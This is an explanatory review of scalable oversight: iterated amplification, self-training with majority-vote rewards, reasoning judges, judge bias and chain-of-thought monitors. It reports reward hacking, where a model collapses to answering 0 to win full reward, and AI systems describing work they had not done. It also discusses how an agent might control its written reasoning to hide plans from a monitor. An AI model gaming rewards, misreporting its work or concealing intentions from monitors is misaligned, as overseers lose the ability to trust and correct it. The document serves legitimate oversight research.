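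They did agree that the scheme could not be too much slower than its rivals. Yudkowsky said it could perhaps be 20 times slower and still be workable, but not a million times. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless. This is a strong reason to keep the evaluator's 100 runs out of the finished product and to grade only a sample in training.

Stuart Armstrong objected on a different ground, that it may not make sense to call an agent "still aligned" once its capacity has grown.

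### The difficulty of proving anything

A proof might have settled the argument, but amplification is hard to analyse mathematically. According to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a critique of ALBA, an analysis would need a mathematical model of people as thinkers with limited computation. No existing model of an agent implied that amplification would work. Christiano's idealised version of amplification is an endless tree in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies. Even if theorists found a kind of agent for which such a tree gives good answers, they would still have to show that people are that kind of agent.

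Another objection in the critique is that ALBA rests on a series of plausible claims, which are hard to act on. A person can find it plausible that 100 runs judge better than one without being able to explain in detail why, and a researcher would need that explanation to have something to prove.

Christiano answered in the comments that he did not expect a formal proof. He was aiming for an argument from plausible assumptions about the world, with very good evidence for those assumptions. He also thought researchers could analyse amplification without a full theory of limited reasoning, because they only need to show that the process gets smarter without introducing harmful optimisation. When a commenter asked how anyone could be confident of that, Christiano replied that he could watch an engineer build a toaster, check that it toasts bread, and reasonably use it without any philosophical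 theory of how engineers think. The commenter responded that some objects, such as a microprocessor with a hidden backdoor, are much harder to check.

The toaster comparison works best early in the loop, when the person understands the work better than the model does. In later rounds, the evaluator consists mostly of runs of a model that is more capable than the person, which makes it more like the microprocessor.

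### The first experiments

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn anything without an outside source of correct answers. They chose five small mathematical tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. Another task used a permutation, a rule that rearranges 64 items. The model had to work out where an item would end up after the rule was applied up to 63 times.

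A short hand-written program took the person's place, and it contained only a method for splitting questions. To find where an item lands after 13 applications of the rule, the program queries the model for where the item lands after six, queries it again for where the resulting item lands after another six, and looks up one more step in the rule. The program can answer questions about two or three applications without the model. Once the model had learned to answer those, the program and model together could answer questions about four to seven applications, and the model could then learn to answer those too. Repeating this step extended the model's range to 15 applications, then 31, and finally 63.

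A real person's time would be expensive, so they trained a second model to predict how the program splits questions and combines answers. This predictor worked with the main model to produce most of the training examples. They therefore consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

The loop learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training did, but it used about twice as much computation per question. As expected, the main model was always a little less accurate than the slow combination it was copying. For stability, the combination used an average of the model's recent versions instead of the latest one. This is a mild form of Christiano's precaution of consulting an older copy.

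The results show that a model can learn from a target built partly from its own answers without training becoming unstable, which was far from obvious beforehand. They provide little evidence about judging, because the model copied the slow system's answers and no evaluator graded anything. Each answer also took only 3 to 10 calls to the model and as many to the predictor, far from a ratio of 100. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. Every task came with a correct method for splitting it up, and Yudkowsky thought finding such a method might be impossible.

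### Amplification in 2025 and 2026

At least one major laboratory still includes the basic idea in its plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it amplified oversight. The goal is for the evaluator to judge as well as a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Developers would pursue this by breaking each question that is too hard to judge into questions they believe people can judge.

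The start-up Deep Cogito has applied the loop to large language models. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, which a small team had developed in about 75 days. For amplification, the company lets a model use more computation to find a better answer, for example by reasoning in writing, checking answers or sampling several of them. It then trains the model to reach the better answer more directly. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended this to a model with 671 billion parameters, which roughly matched the 2025 R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 60% shorter chains of reasoning. All eight models together cost less than $3.5 million to train.

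If distillation had moved some of the thinking into the model's parameters, we would expect shorter reasoning at the same level of performance. The shorter reasoning is therefore fair evidence for the step in which a model learns to do in one second what used to take 100, although the two companies' models also differ in other ways. Deep Cogito calls its method an alignment strategy, but the results it announced are scores on tests of ability. The company also presents the method as a way past the limits of human overseers, whereas Christiano puts a person in charge of each amplification so that the person's values guide the result.

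In *LoOPSD* (2026), the slower teacher is the current model with some layers repeated, so it computes more before producing each token. The ordinary model learns from this teacher. The researchers then search the improved model for a new set of layers worth repeating, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when no repetition helps on validation questions. Each new student needs a new teacher for the same reason that M1 needed a new evaluator. The stopping rule also addresses the problem of Yudkowsky's Go network, because the validation questions show when extra computation has stopped helping.

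Many runs can also act as an evaluator by voting. *TTRL* (2025) has a model answer a question 64 times and takes the most common answer as correct. It then trains the same model on 32 of those answers, rewarding the ones that agree with the vote. The method improved scores on several benchmarks without being given the correct answers. But it uses 64 runs to grade 32 answers, which is only two runs per judgement, and none of those runs checks an answer for flaws.

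*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, which more runs will fix. Or its most likely answer may be wrong, in which case more runs make the vote more likely to pick it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With 64 runs, the right answer wins the vote by chance about three times in ten. With 10,000 runs, it almost never wins, so giving the evaluator more compute makes it wrong more often.

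When this kind of training goes on for too long, the model can learn to give the same answer in every run, regardless of the question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a model's reward suddenly rose while its accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. By then it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that correctly calculated that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Because all its runs answered 0, it received the full reward.

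Christiano saw a similar danger in using a single model for both roles, where the model's influence on its grades earns it more reward. Here ordinary training caused the problem, without any plan. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a bonus for rare answers as a remedy. In the simplest case it analyses, where one answer leads and the model gives G answers to each question, the bonus prevents collapse if its weight exceeds 1/log(G − 1). The weight must be two to three times larger if the bonus is added at a later step in the calculation. The bonus keeps the model producing other answers, but it does not show which of them is right.

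A vote leaves out most of what Christiano had in mind, because it doesn't involve splitting the question or examining the parts. *RecurSE* (2026) comes closer. A judge model grades answers against a list of rules and explains each verdict, and an identical copy then audits the explanation. Training on the audit scores improves the judge, and the auditor receives the same update after every step, so it improves too. When the auditor gave only yes-or-no verdicts, the rewards rose but the judge became no more accurate. Numerical scores worked better, but without correct answers from outside, the rewards eventually stopped rising and the judge did worse on unfamiliar material.

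An outside check can keep such a loop reliable for longer. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), each generation of a model learned from the previous generation's plans that separate software had identified as valid. Performance on planning problems more than doubled within five generations. The rules of Go provide the same kind of check for AlphaGo Zero. Christiano designed his scheme for questions where no such check exists, so this success does not carry over to them.

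None of these experiments measured whether a model's aims survive repeated distillation, but *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) offers some evidence. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as misanthropy or a mystical optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and reliably grew stronger only when the same model went on learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This growth disappeared when each cycle started from a fresh model. The result favours Christiano's original series of separate models over the version that saves computation by continuously training one model. It is only partly reassuring, because a good trait could fade in the same way as a bad one, and these models had no amplified evaluator to keep it in place.

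Developers would especially like such an evaluator for research, which people already find hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines whether AI systems could take over alignment research. It concludes that iterated amplification and related proposals, such as debate between models, may or may not work for research tasks without clear standards of success. Developers might split such a task into pieces that are easier to judge, but good performance on the pieces would have to reliably indicate good performance on the whole, even after training ends.

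## Letting a judge model think longer

One way to raise the compute ratio is to give a single judge model more thinking time before its verdict. This is simpler than splitting the judgement among many runs, because nobody has to plan how to divide the work and combine the results.

### Three ways to spend the time

The kind of judge that uses the least computation reads a question and an answer and outputs a number without writing anything first. It gives an answer the same number every time, so running it again is pointless. A reasoning judge writes out its thoughts before its verdict, so it can use more computation in several ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, write a separate chain for each step of the answer, or judge the same answer several times and take a majority vote.

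Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, tried all three. They used ordinary reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, with no special training as judges, and instructed them to finish with a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Before a model writes either digit, it gives each a raw number, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, for how strongly it favours that digit. The judge's score is

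s = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₀ + e^ℓ₁)

If ℓ₁ is 2 and ℓ₀ is 0, the score is 0.88, which indicates fairly high confidence that the answer is right. When the judge scores an answer step by step, it receives the question and every step so far, and scores only the latest step.

### Finding the first mistake

Kim and colleagues tested the judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 math solutions written by 12 language models. Human experts had marked the first wrong paragraph in each solution, if there was one, and the judge had to find it. The score, out of 100, goes down when the judge misses a mistake, puts it in the wrong place or reports one that isn't there.

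The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so checking each step separately takes about as much computing power as judging the whole solution eight times and taking a vote. This makes the comparison between the two methods fair. The results below are for a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The four problem sets run roughly from easy to hard, starting with the school-level word problems of GSM8K.

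| Method | Model runs per solution | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote of eight readings | 8 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Step by step | about 8 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Step by step, eight votes on each step | about 60 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 |

Step-by-step checking beat voting only narrowly here, but it also did better with the other three reasoning models. This fits Pandit and colleagues' finding that sixteen hurried readings of a proof couldn't replace a careful one. Combining checking and voting raised the model's score above the 78.3 of a specially trained 72-billion-parameter judge.

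Kim and colleagues conclude that judges get steadily better as they write more reasoning tokens. This holds on average, but on GSM8K, judging step by step lowered the judge's score from 83.9 to 80.3. One likely reason is that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of good steps, it will object to about 15% of perfect eight-step solutions. On hard problems, the extra mistakes the judge catches outweigh these false alarms, but on easy ones a single reading already finds most of the mistakes. Voting on each step would remove many of the false alarms, which may be why the method that used the most compute did best even on GSM8K.

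The gain also varied greatly between models. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, rose from 50.9 with one reading to 82.4 with step-by-step checks and votes. Its successor, QwQ-32B, had less to gain because it started at 74.5, and it reached 82.0. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with a single reading, higher than any of the open models scored with 60 readings.

The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted about one in six wrong answers when judging each answer as a whole and about one in ten when judging step by step. But judging step by step also raised the share of correct answers it rejected from one in nine to about one in three. Kim and colleagues examined 90 correct answers that a smaller judge had rejected, and in 44% of them the step it marked as wrong did contain an error, although the solution still reached the right result. A developer who wants to know whether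 a model reasons soundly would count these rejections as correct.

### More judging or more answers

A developer can also use a judge to improve a model's answers without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and a judge picks one. With a fixed budget, the developer has to choose between more answers and more careful judging.

To compare careful judging with writing more answers, Kim and colleagues had three models write 64 answers to every question in seven sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, almost 300,000 answers in all. A single answer was right 38.2% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged its score for the whole answer with a combined score for the steps. When it picked from eight answers per question, its choices were right 52.0% of the time. A 72-billion-parameter judge that scores steps without reasoning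 reached 48.2% with eight answers and 50.6% with 64. Using the reasoning judge with eight answers took a similar amount of total computation to using the larger judge with 64, so careful judging did at least as well as writing eight times as many answers.

The reasoning judge's 1.4-point lead is small and may not be real, since Kim and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 47.6% to 55.6% for best-of-eight. Their test on economics, engineering and law questions gives some support for a lead. The reasoning judge scored 58.3% with eight answers, while the best of four non-reasoning judges scored 55.1% with 64 answers.

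One way to estimate the compute a model uses is to multiply its parameters by the tokens it writes. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes a 1,000-token answer and a judge with 7 billion parameters writes 3,000 tokens evaluating it. The judge writes three times as many tokens but uses only (7 × 3,000) / (70 × 1,000) = 0.3 times as much compute. A small judge can therefore think at length and still use less compute than the model it judges.

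Giving a judge more answers to choose from can even lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest score favours both good answers and overrated ones, and a larger set is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. With one weak judge in the experiment, accuracy rose to 40.2% with two answers and then fell to 35.5% with 64, which is worse than picking an answer at random. Better judging makes the errors smaller, so it lets a developer choose from more answers safely. Better judging can't help much when there are only one or two answers, because they may all be wrong.

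In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 50% of the problems right with one answer each. When it chose from eight of its own answers to each problem, its score rose to between 67% and 73%, depending on whether it was given the full reasoning or just a summary. A perfect judge would have reached 83%. The model had no extra information when judging, so this is good evidence that extra computation can help by itself. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was just five to seven problems.

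### Judges that learn to reason

Developers need judges for advice, summaries and conversation as well as for mathematics problems, whose answers are plainly right or wrong. For these other tasks, it is less obvious what a judge should spend extra time on. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge at DeepSeek for questions of all kinds. It writes its own criteria for the question, criticises each answer by those criteria, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. Training rewarded it when the best answer got the highest score.

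Liu and colleagues use more computation by running the judge several times and adding up the scores. The judge may generate different criteria in each run, so it considers the answers from more angles. The totals also allow finer distinctions than a ten-point scale.

Averaged over several benchmarks, the judge's accuracy was 67.9% with one run, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32, so the last 24 runs added less than half a point. The gain from the first few runs is also overstated, because Liu and colleagues had to add some randomness to the judge's choice of words to get varied verdicts, and this made a single verdict less reliable. Without the randomness, one run scored 69.9%, only 1.1 points below the result with 32 runs.

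Throwing out bad verdicts worked better than collecting more verdicts. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to recognise sound criticism and counted only the half of the verdicts it rated highest. With this filter, eight runs scored 72.0%, a point more than 32 runs without it. With the filter, 32 runs scored 72.8%.

Running a judge repeatedly helps little if it always reaches the same verdict. Liu and colleagues also trained a more conventional judge on the same base model and, as far as they could, the same data. It gained 0.6 points from eight runs, while their own design gained 2.7. Another judge, which wrote very different criticisms each time but gave nearly the same score, gained 0.3.

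Meta's *J1* shows how much a judge can improve by learning to reason about its verdicts. To train the judge, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. For mathematics, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. For everyday requests, they created the worse answer by having a model garble the request slightly and answer the garbled version, which gave a plausible answer to the wrong question. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, because judge models often favour whichever answer comes first.

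After training on 22,000 such pairs, an 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 55.5% to 59.8% on a large benchmark, and a 70-billion-parameter judge from 65.8% to 69.6%. Both had learned to set out criteria, write their own answer for comparison and recheck their conclusions. Taking a vote across 32 runs then added 1.5 points for the small judge and 0.8 for the large one, so the gains from training were roughly three to five times as large as those from voting.

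Reasoning at length does not reliably make a model a better judge. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned long reasoning from R1's outputs but had not been trained to judge. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, it scored 46.0%, while the ordinary Llama model scored 48.6% and J1 scored 60.0%. This is weak evidence that long reasoning does harm, because the 2.6-point drop is only nine of the 350 comparisons and the same model beat ordinary Llama on all the other benchmarks. But it does show that a model can reason for much longer without judging any better on a hard test.

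Liu and colleagues report a similar case, in which R1 judged 300 comparisons less accurately than a smaller DeepSeek model. They infer that long reasoning doesn't help much with general judging. But the smaller model had been through the first stage of their training for judges and R1 had not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of long reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that reasoning helped judges a lot in mathematics without any such training. Long reasoning probably helps most where a judge can work out for itself whether a step is correct.

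All these tests use fixed sets of answers, written by models that had not been trained to get past these particular judges. Answers from models trained to do that are a much harder test for a judge.

### The arithmetic of voting

In theory, voting should help far more than this. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, so that a mistake in one run makes a mistake in the next no more likely. A vote of five is right if at least three runs are right:

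10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Voting raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 84%. By the same calculation, it lowers a weaker judge's accuracy from 45% to 41%.

J1's larger model was right 69.6% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, a vote over 32 of its judgments would have been right about 99% of the time, but it was right only 70.4% of the time.

The main reason is that 70% is an average, and the judge's accuracy can differ from question to question. Suppose it is always right on half the questions and right only 40% of the time on the other half, which averages to 70%. Voting can't improve its accuracy on the easy half, and taking the majority of five votes lowers its accuracy on the hard half from 40% to 32%. Overall accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, and with thousands of votes it would approach 50%. The judge's mistakes are hardly independent, because if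 it gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again.

For this reason, a developer can't tell from a judge's average accuracy whether voting will help. If every run makes the same error, checking step by step is more likely to help than voting, because the judge has to do new work on each step. It may still repeat the error, though.

### Judges with the same blind spots

A developer might hope for more independence from a jury of different models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how different such models really are. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. An older measure of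 similarity corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two models that give different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing, and so that it accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

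Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. Some correlation is expected even without bias, since a good judge resembles other good models and should mark them highly. But after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

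In one example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. A plausible explanation is that a judge without a key compares each answer with the one it would give, and so accepts answers that share its mistakes. Thinking longer may only make it more confident, because it will reach the same answer again.

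The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They warn that this could undermine juries of models, because the members would miss the same faults. The experiment shows only a correlation, in models from 2024 and earlier answering multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues could not test the cause directly, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

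In the simplest case of a high compute ratio, the evaluator and evaluatee are copies of the same model. The bias should be strongest there, because no two models are more alike. Earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite found that judge models favour their own outputs.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems work on 15 open scientific problems. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 resulting papers four times and found breaches of scientific integrity in 114, mostly because the systems described work they had not done. Despite the repeated checks, human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems it judged. It wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed, and the runner-up wrote six. It may have been the best of the nine, since it also does well on other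 tests, but a judge that favours its own kind of work would produce the same ranking.

### Reading the evaluatee's reasoning

A judge that keeps thinking about the same answer eventually runs out of evidence. Developers can give it more by letting it read the reasoning the evaluatee wrote before answering. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how much this helps. Their evaluator is a monitor, a model that looks at an AI agent's work and decides whether the agent misbehaved in some specified way, such as by cheating on a test.

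A monitor's score is the share of misbehaviour it catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, because one of the two rates is zero. One that flags at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor gets better at watching a strong agent when it thinks for longer. If the monitor can also read the agent's reasoning, it starts from a higher score and gains more from each increase in thinking time. This makes sense, because a monitor that sees only the agent's actions has to guess their purpose, and more thinking produces more guesses. If the agent states its purpose in its reasoning, the monitor mainly needs time to find that passage and check it against what the agent did. It also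 helped to ask the agent follow-up questions and let the monitor read the agent's reasoning about them.

The monitor also does better when the agent reasons for longer, because it has more to read. Developers can often match the ability of a large model at low reasoning effort by using a smaller model at high effort. Reasoning effort is the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation in total.

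That finding complicates the case for a high compute ratio. Replacing the large model with the small one increases the evaluated system's computation, which lowers the ratio if the monitor's budget stays the same, yet the monitor catches more. Limiting an agent to very few reasoning tokens raises the ratio but removes some of the monitor's best evidence. Slowing the agent down avoids this problem because it leaves the reasoning unchanged.

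All of this depends on the written reasoning being an accurate record of the agent's thinking. An agent that could control what it wrote in its reasoning might hide its intentions from the monitor while still using the reasoning to plan. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests whether models have this control. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write only in lower case, to avoid certain words connected with the problem, or to end every sentence with a given word. They counted how often a model obeyed.

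Thirteen reasoning models obeyed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it and kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring them made them obey slightly more often. An automated search for prompts to make the models more obedient found ones that worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

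Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced that control, and one small open model lost more than 90% of it during training. The smaller model at higher effort is again the safer choice, because smaller size and longer reasoning both go with less control.

However, writing in lower case is very different from concealing a plan. OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use a model that has bad aims and a reason to hide them. Such a model might need to leave out only one revealing sentence, which could be easier than following a rule in every line. The researchers also don't know why control is so low now, or whether it will stay low. OpenAI has therefore begun reporting the measurement for its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

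## How much extra thinking makes up for a weaker model

An evaluator that is a copy of the model it judges starts out equally capable. Developers may instead want to use an older model they already trust to check a newer, better one. The older model then needs enough extra thinking to make up for its lower quality before it gains any advantage. How much it needs depends on the rate at which thinking time can substitute for model quality.

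### A formula for the exchange rate

Researchers usually use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a stand-in for its quality. The simplest formula adds the contributions of training and thinking:

skill = a × log(training compute) + b × log(thinking compute)

With logarithms to base 10, ten times as much training adds a to a model's skill, and ten times as much thinking adds b. Suppose the evaluatee had R times as much training as the evaluator, which puts it ahead by a × log R. An evaluator that thinks k times as much gains b × log k. The two are level when these amounts are equal, so

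k = R^(a/b)

Suppose ten times more training improves a model as much as ten times more thinking. A model with a hundredth of the training then needs a hundred times the thinking to perform as well. If ten times more training helps twice as much as ten times more thinking, the model needs 10,000 times the thinking.

Jones (2021) measured the rate in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The players were versions of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. Jones varied how much a player thought by changing the size of this search, from 1 position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training had about the same effect as 15 times as much thinking, which makes a/b about 1.18. A hundredfold gap in training is two tenfold gaps, so the weaker player needs about 15 × 15 = 225 times as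 much thinking to match the stronger one.

At that rate, if both models compute at the same speed, the evaluator would spend nearly four hours on an answer that took the evaluatee a minute. As in Christiano's scheme, developers could do this for only a sample of outputs. This much thinking would only make the evaluator equal to the evaluatee. A thousandfold gap would take 3,375 times the thinking, which is far outside the range Jones tested.

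The logarithms are well supported, at least in the middle of the range. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that a player's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on wins and losses, rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute in Hex, and that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. For thinking, the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that OpenAI's straight-line charts for its o1 model have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal gain in score multiplies the computing power needed. Running a model thousands of times and keeping the best solution gives similar lines between scores of about 20% and 80%, with flatter stretches at either end that the formula leaves out.

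### Where the rate changes in board games

Turn-based games suit this question better than Leong's StarCraft II test, because nothing on the board moves while a player thinks. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated Jones's Hex experiments and extended them to stronger play. They found that strength follows an S-curve in both training and thinking, so the amount of thinking needed to replace training depends on how good the players already are. Among weak players, it took about 40 times as much thinking to replace ten times as much training. Among strong ones, about 13 times as much thinking replaced 40 times as much training. To make up for a hundredfold gap in training, a weak player would therefore need about 1,600 times as much thinking, and a strong one about 24 times as much.

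Both numbers go beyond what the data support. Villalobos and Atkinson found that trading training for extra thinking stayed efficient only up to a 40-fold difference in training, so even a hundredfold gap is too wide. Near perfect play, the trade stopped working. A larger network couldn't reach perfection without more search, so every player at that level needed a certain amount of both.

The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, have measured how much extra time an old version needs to match a new one. Their wiki page *Useful data* reports tens of thousands of games between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17. Each side initially had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in short games, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in long games. The testers then gave only the older version more time. The table shows the newer version's lead in Elo points, where a lead of 100 means scoring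 about 64% of the points.

| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead of Stockfish 17, short games | Lead of Stockfish 17, long games |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Stockfish 17 | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 |

In short games, the older version caught up when given a little over six times as much time. Stockfish's developers advertise the same figure, saying that users who upgrade to version 14 can analyse games at least six times faster. In long games, even eight times as much time was not enough, and the developers estimate by extrapolation that it would take 16 times. The exchange rate was not constant because extra time helped a program less when it already had plenty. That is a problem for an evaluator judging a system that also thinks for a long time. The newer version's lead comes from better software as well as training, so these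 games measure how time trades off against quality in general and can't supply a value for a.

The games above started from lopsided openings, which produce more wins and losses. In long games from more balanced openings, the old version with eight times as much time trailed by only 7 points, and 92% of the two-game matches were tied. When both players are nearly good enough never to lose, a difference in skill has little effect on the result. An evaluator could benefit from the same effect on easy material, which has few faults that only a better model would find.

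In an older test on the same page, giving a chess program eight times as much time in long games added 218 Elo points, and searching with eight processors at once for the original time added 179. A chess program can therefore use more processors to get most of the benefit of longer thinking without a longer wait.

### Small language models against large ones

Language models have no single measure of strength like Elo, so researchers compare how many questions they answer correctly. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early comparison, which used high-school competition mathematics. A small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, got extra thinking. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters, had trained on the same amount of data, and answered each question once.

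Snell and colleagues gave a small model and a large model the same total computation, including training. If the small model needs X to train and Y to answer every question once, the large one needs 14X and 14Y. After training, the small model therefore has 13X + 14Y left for answering. The amount per question depends on how many questions there are. If the models process far fewer tokens in answering than in training, the small model can use about 258 times its usual computation on each question. If they process 22 times as many tokens in answering as in training, it can use only about 16 times. One answer from the large model takes 14 times as much computation as one from the small model, so the small model can use about 18 times as much computation per question as the large one in the first case and about 1.1 times as much in the second.

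Jones's rate implies that making up for a 14-fold gap in training takes a ratio of about 22. On easy questions the small model beat the larger one even at a ratio of 1.1, and at 18 it also won on questions of medium difficulty. On the hardest questions it gained very little from any amount of thinking, and a larger model was the better use of computation. Snell and colleagues had sorted the questions by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, so the hardest were the ones it almost never got right. More attempts could be expected to help little there, but this is still a problem for an evaluator, because the faults that matter most may be ones it would almost never notice.

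*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, generating more answers and having a judge pick the best one works better than training on more data when the judge is good and the task is easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

In Snell's experiment, PaLM 2 needed special training before it could revise or check its work at all, while most current models learn to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compiles scores for newer models and groups them by training compute. To score 70% on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders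 of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but the token counts give a factor of about 14.

This factor of 14 is close to Jones's 15, which came from a completely different task. The match is partly luck, because the comparison uses the best models in each group, and these come from different companies and years. Each token from a model with less training also usually takes less computation, because such models tend to be smaller. If the weaker model has a third of the parameters, generating 14 times the tokens takes only about five times the computation.

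Villalobos and Atkinson give wider ranges for language models. For most tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times as much thinking to replace 10 times as much training. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or can be split into easier parts, they expected 100 to 1,000 times as much thinking to replace 100 times as much training.

| Source and task | Thinking that replaces 10 times the training | Thinking needed for a hundredfold gap, if the rate holds |
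|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 225 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex, weak players | 40 times | 1,600 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex, strong players | 5 times | 24 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, reasoning in language | 10 to 32 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA, counted in tokens | 14 times | 200 times |

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much thinking is often worth three to ten times as much training. The rule fits these figures but adds no evidence, since it draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, thinking and training can be traded for each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

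Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra attempts could make up for a much larger gap in training on programs with automatic tests and on formal proofs. There, a model could match one with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training by making up to a million times as many attempts, because a computer can check which one works. This is of little use to an evaluator, because if an automatic check takes little compute, developers can run it directly on the evaluatee's output.

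### When the strong model gains more from thinking

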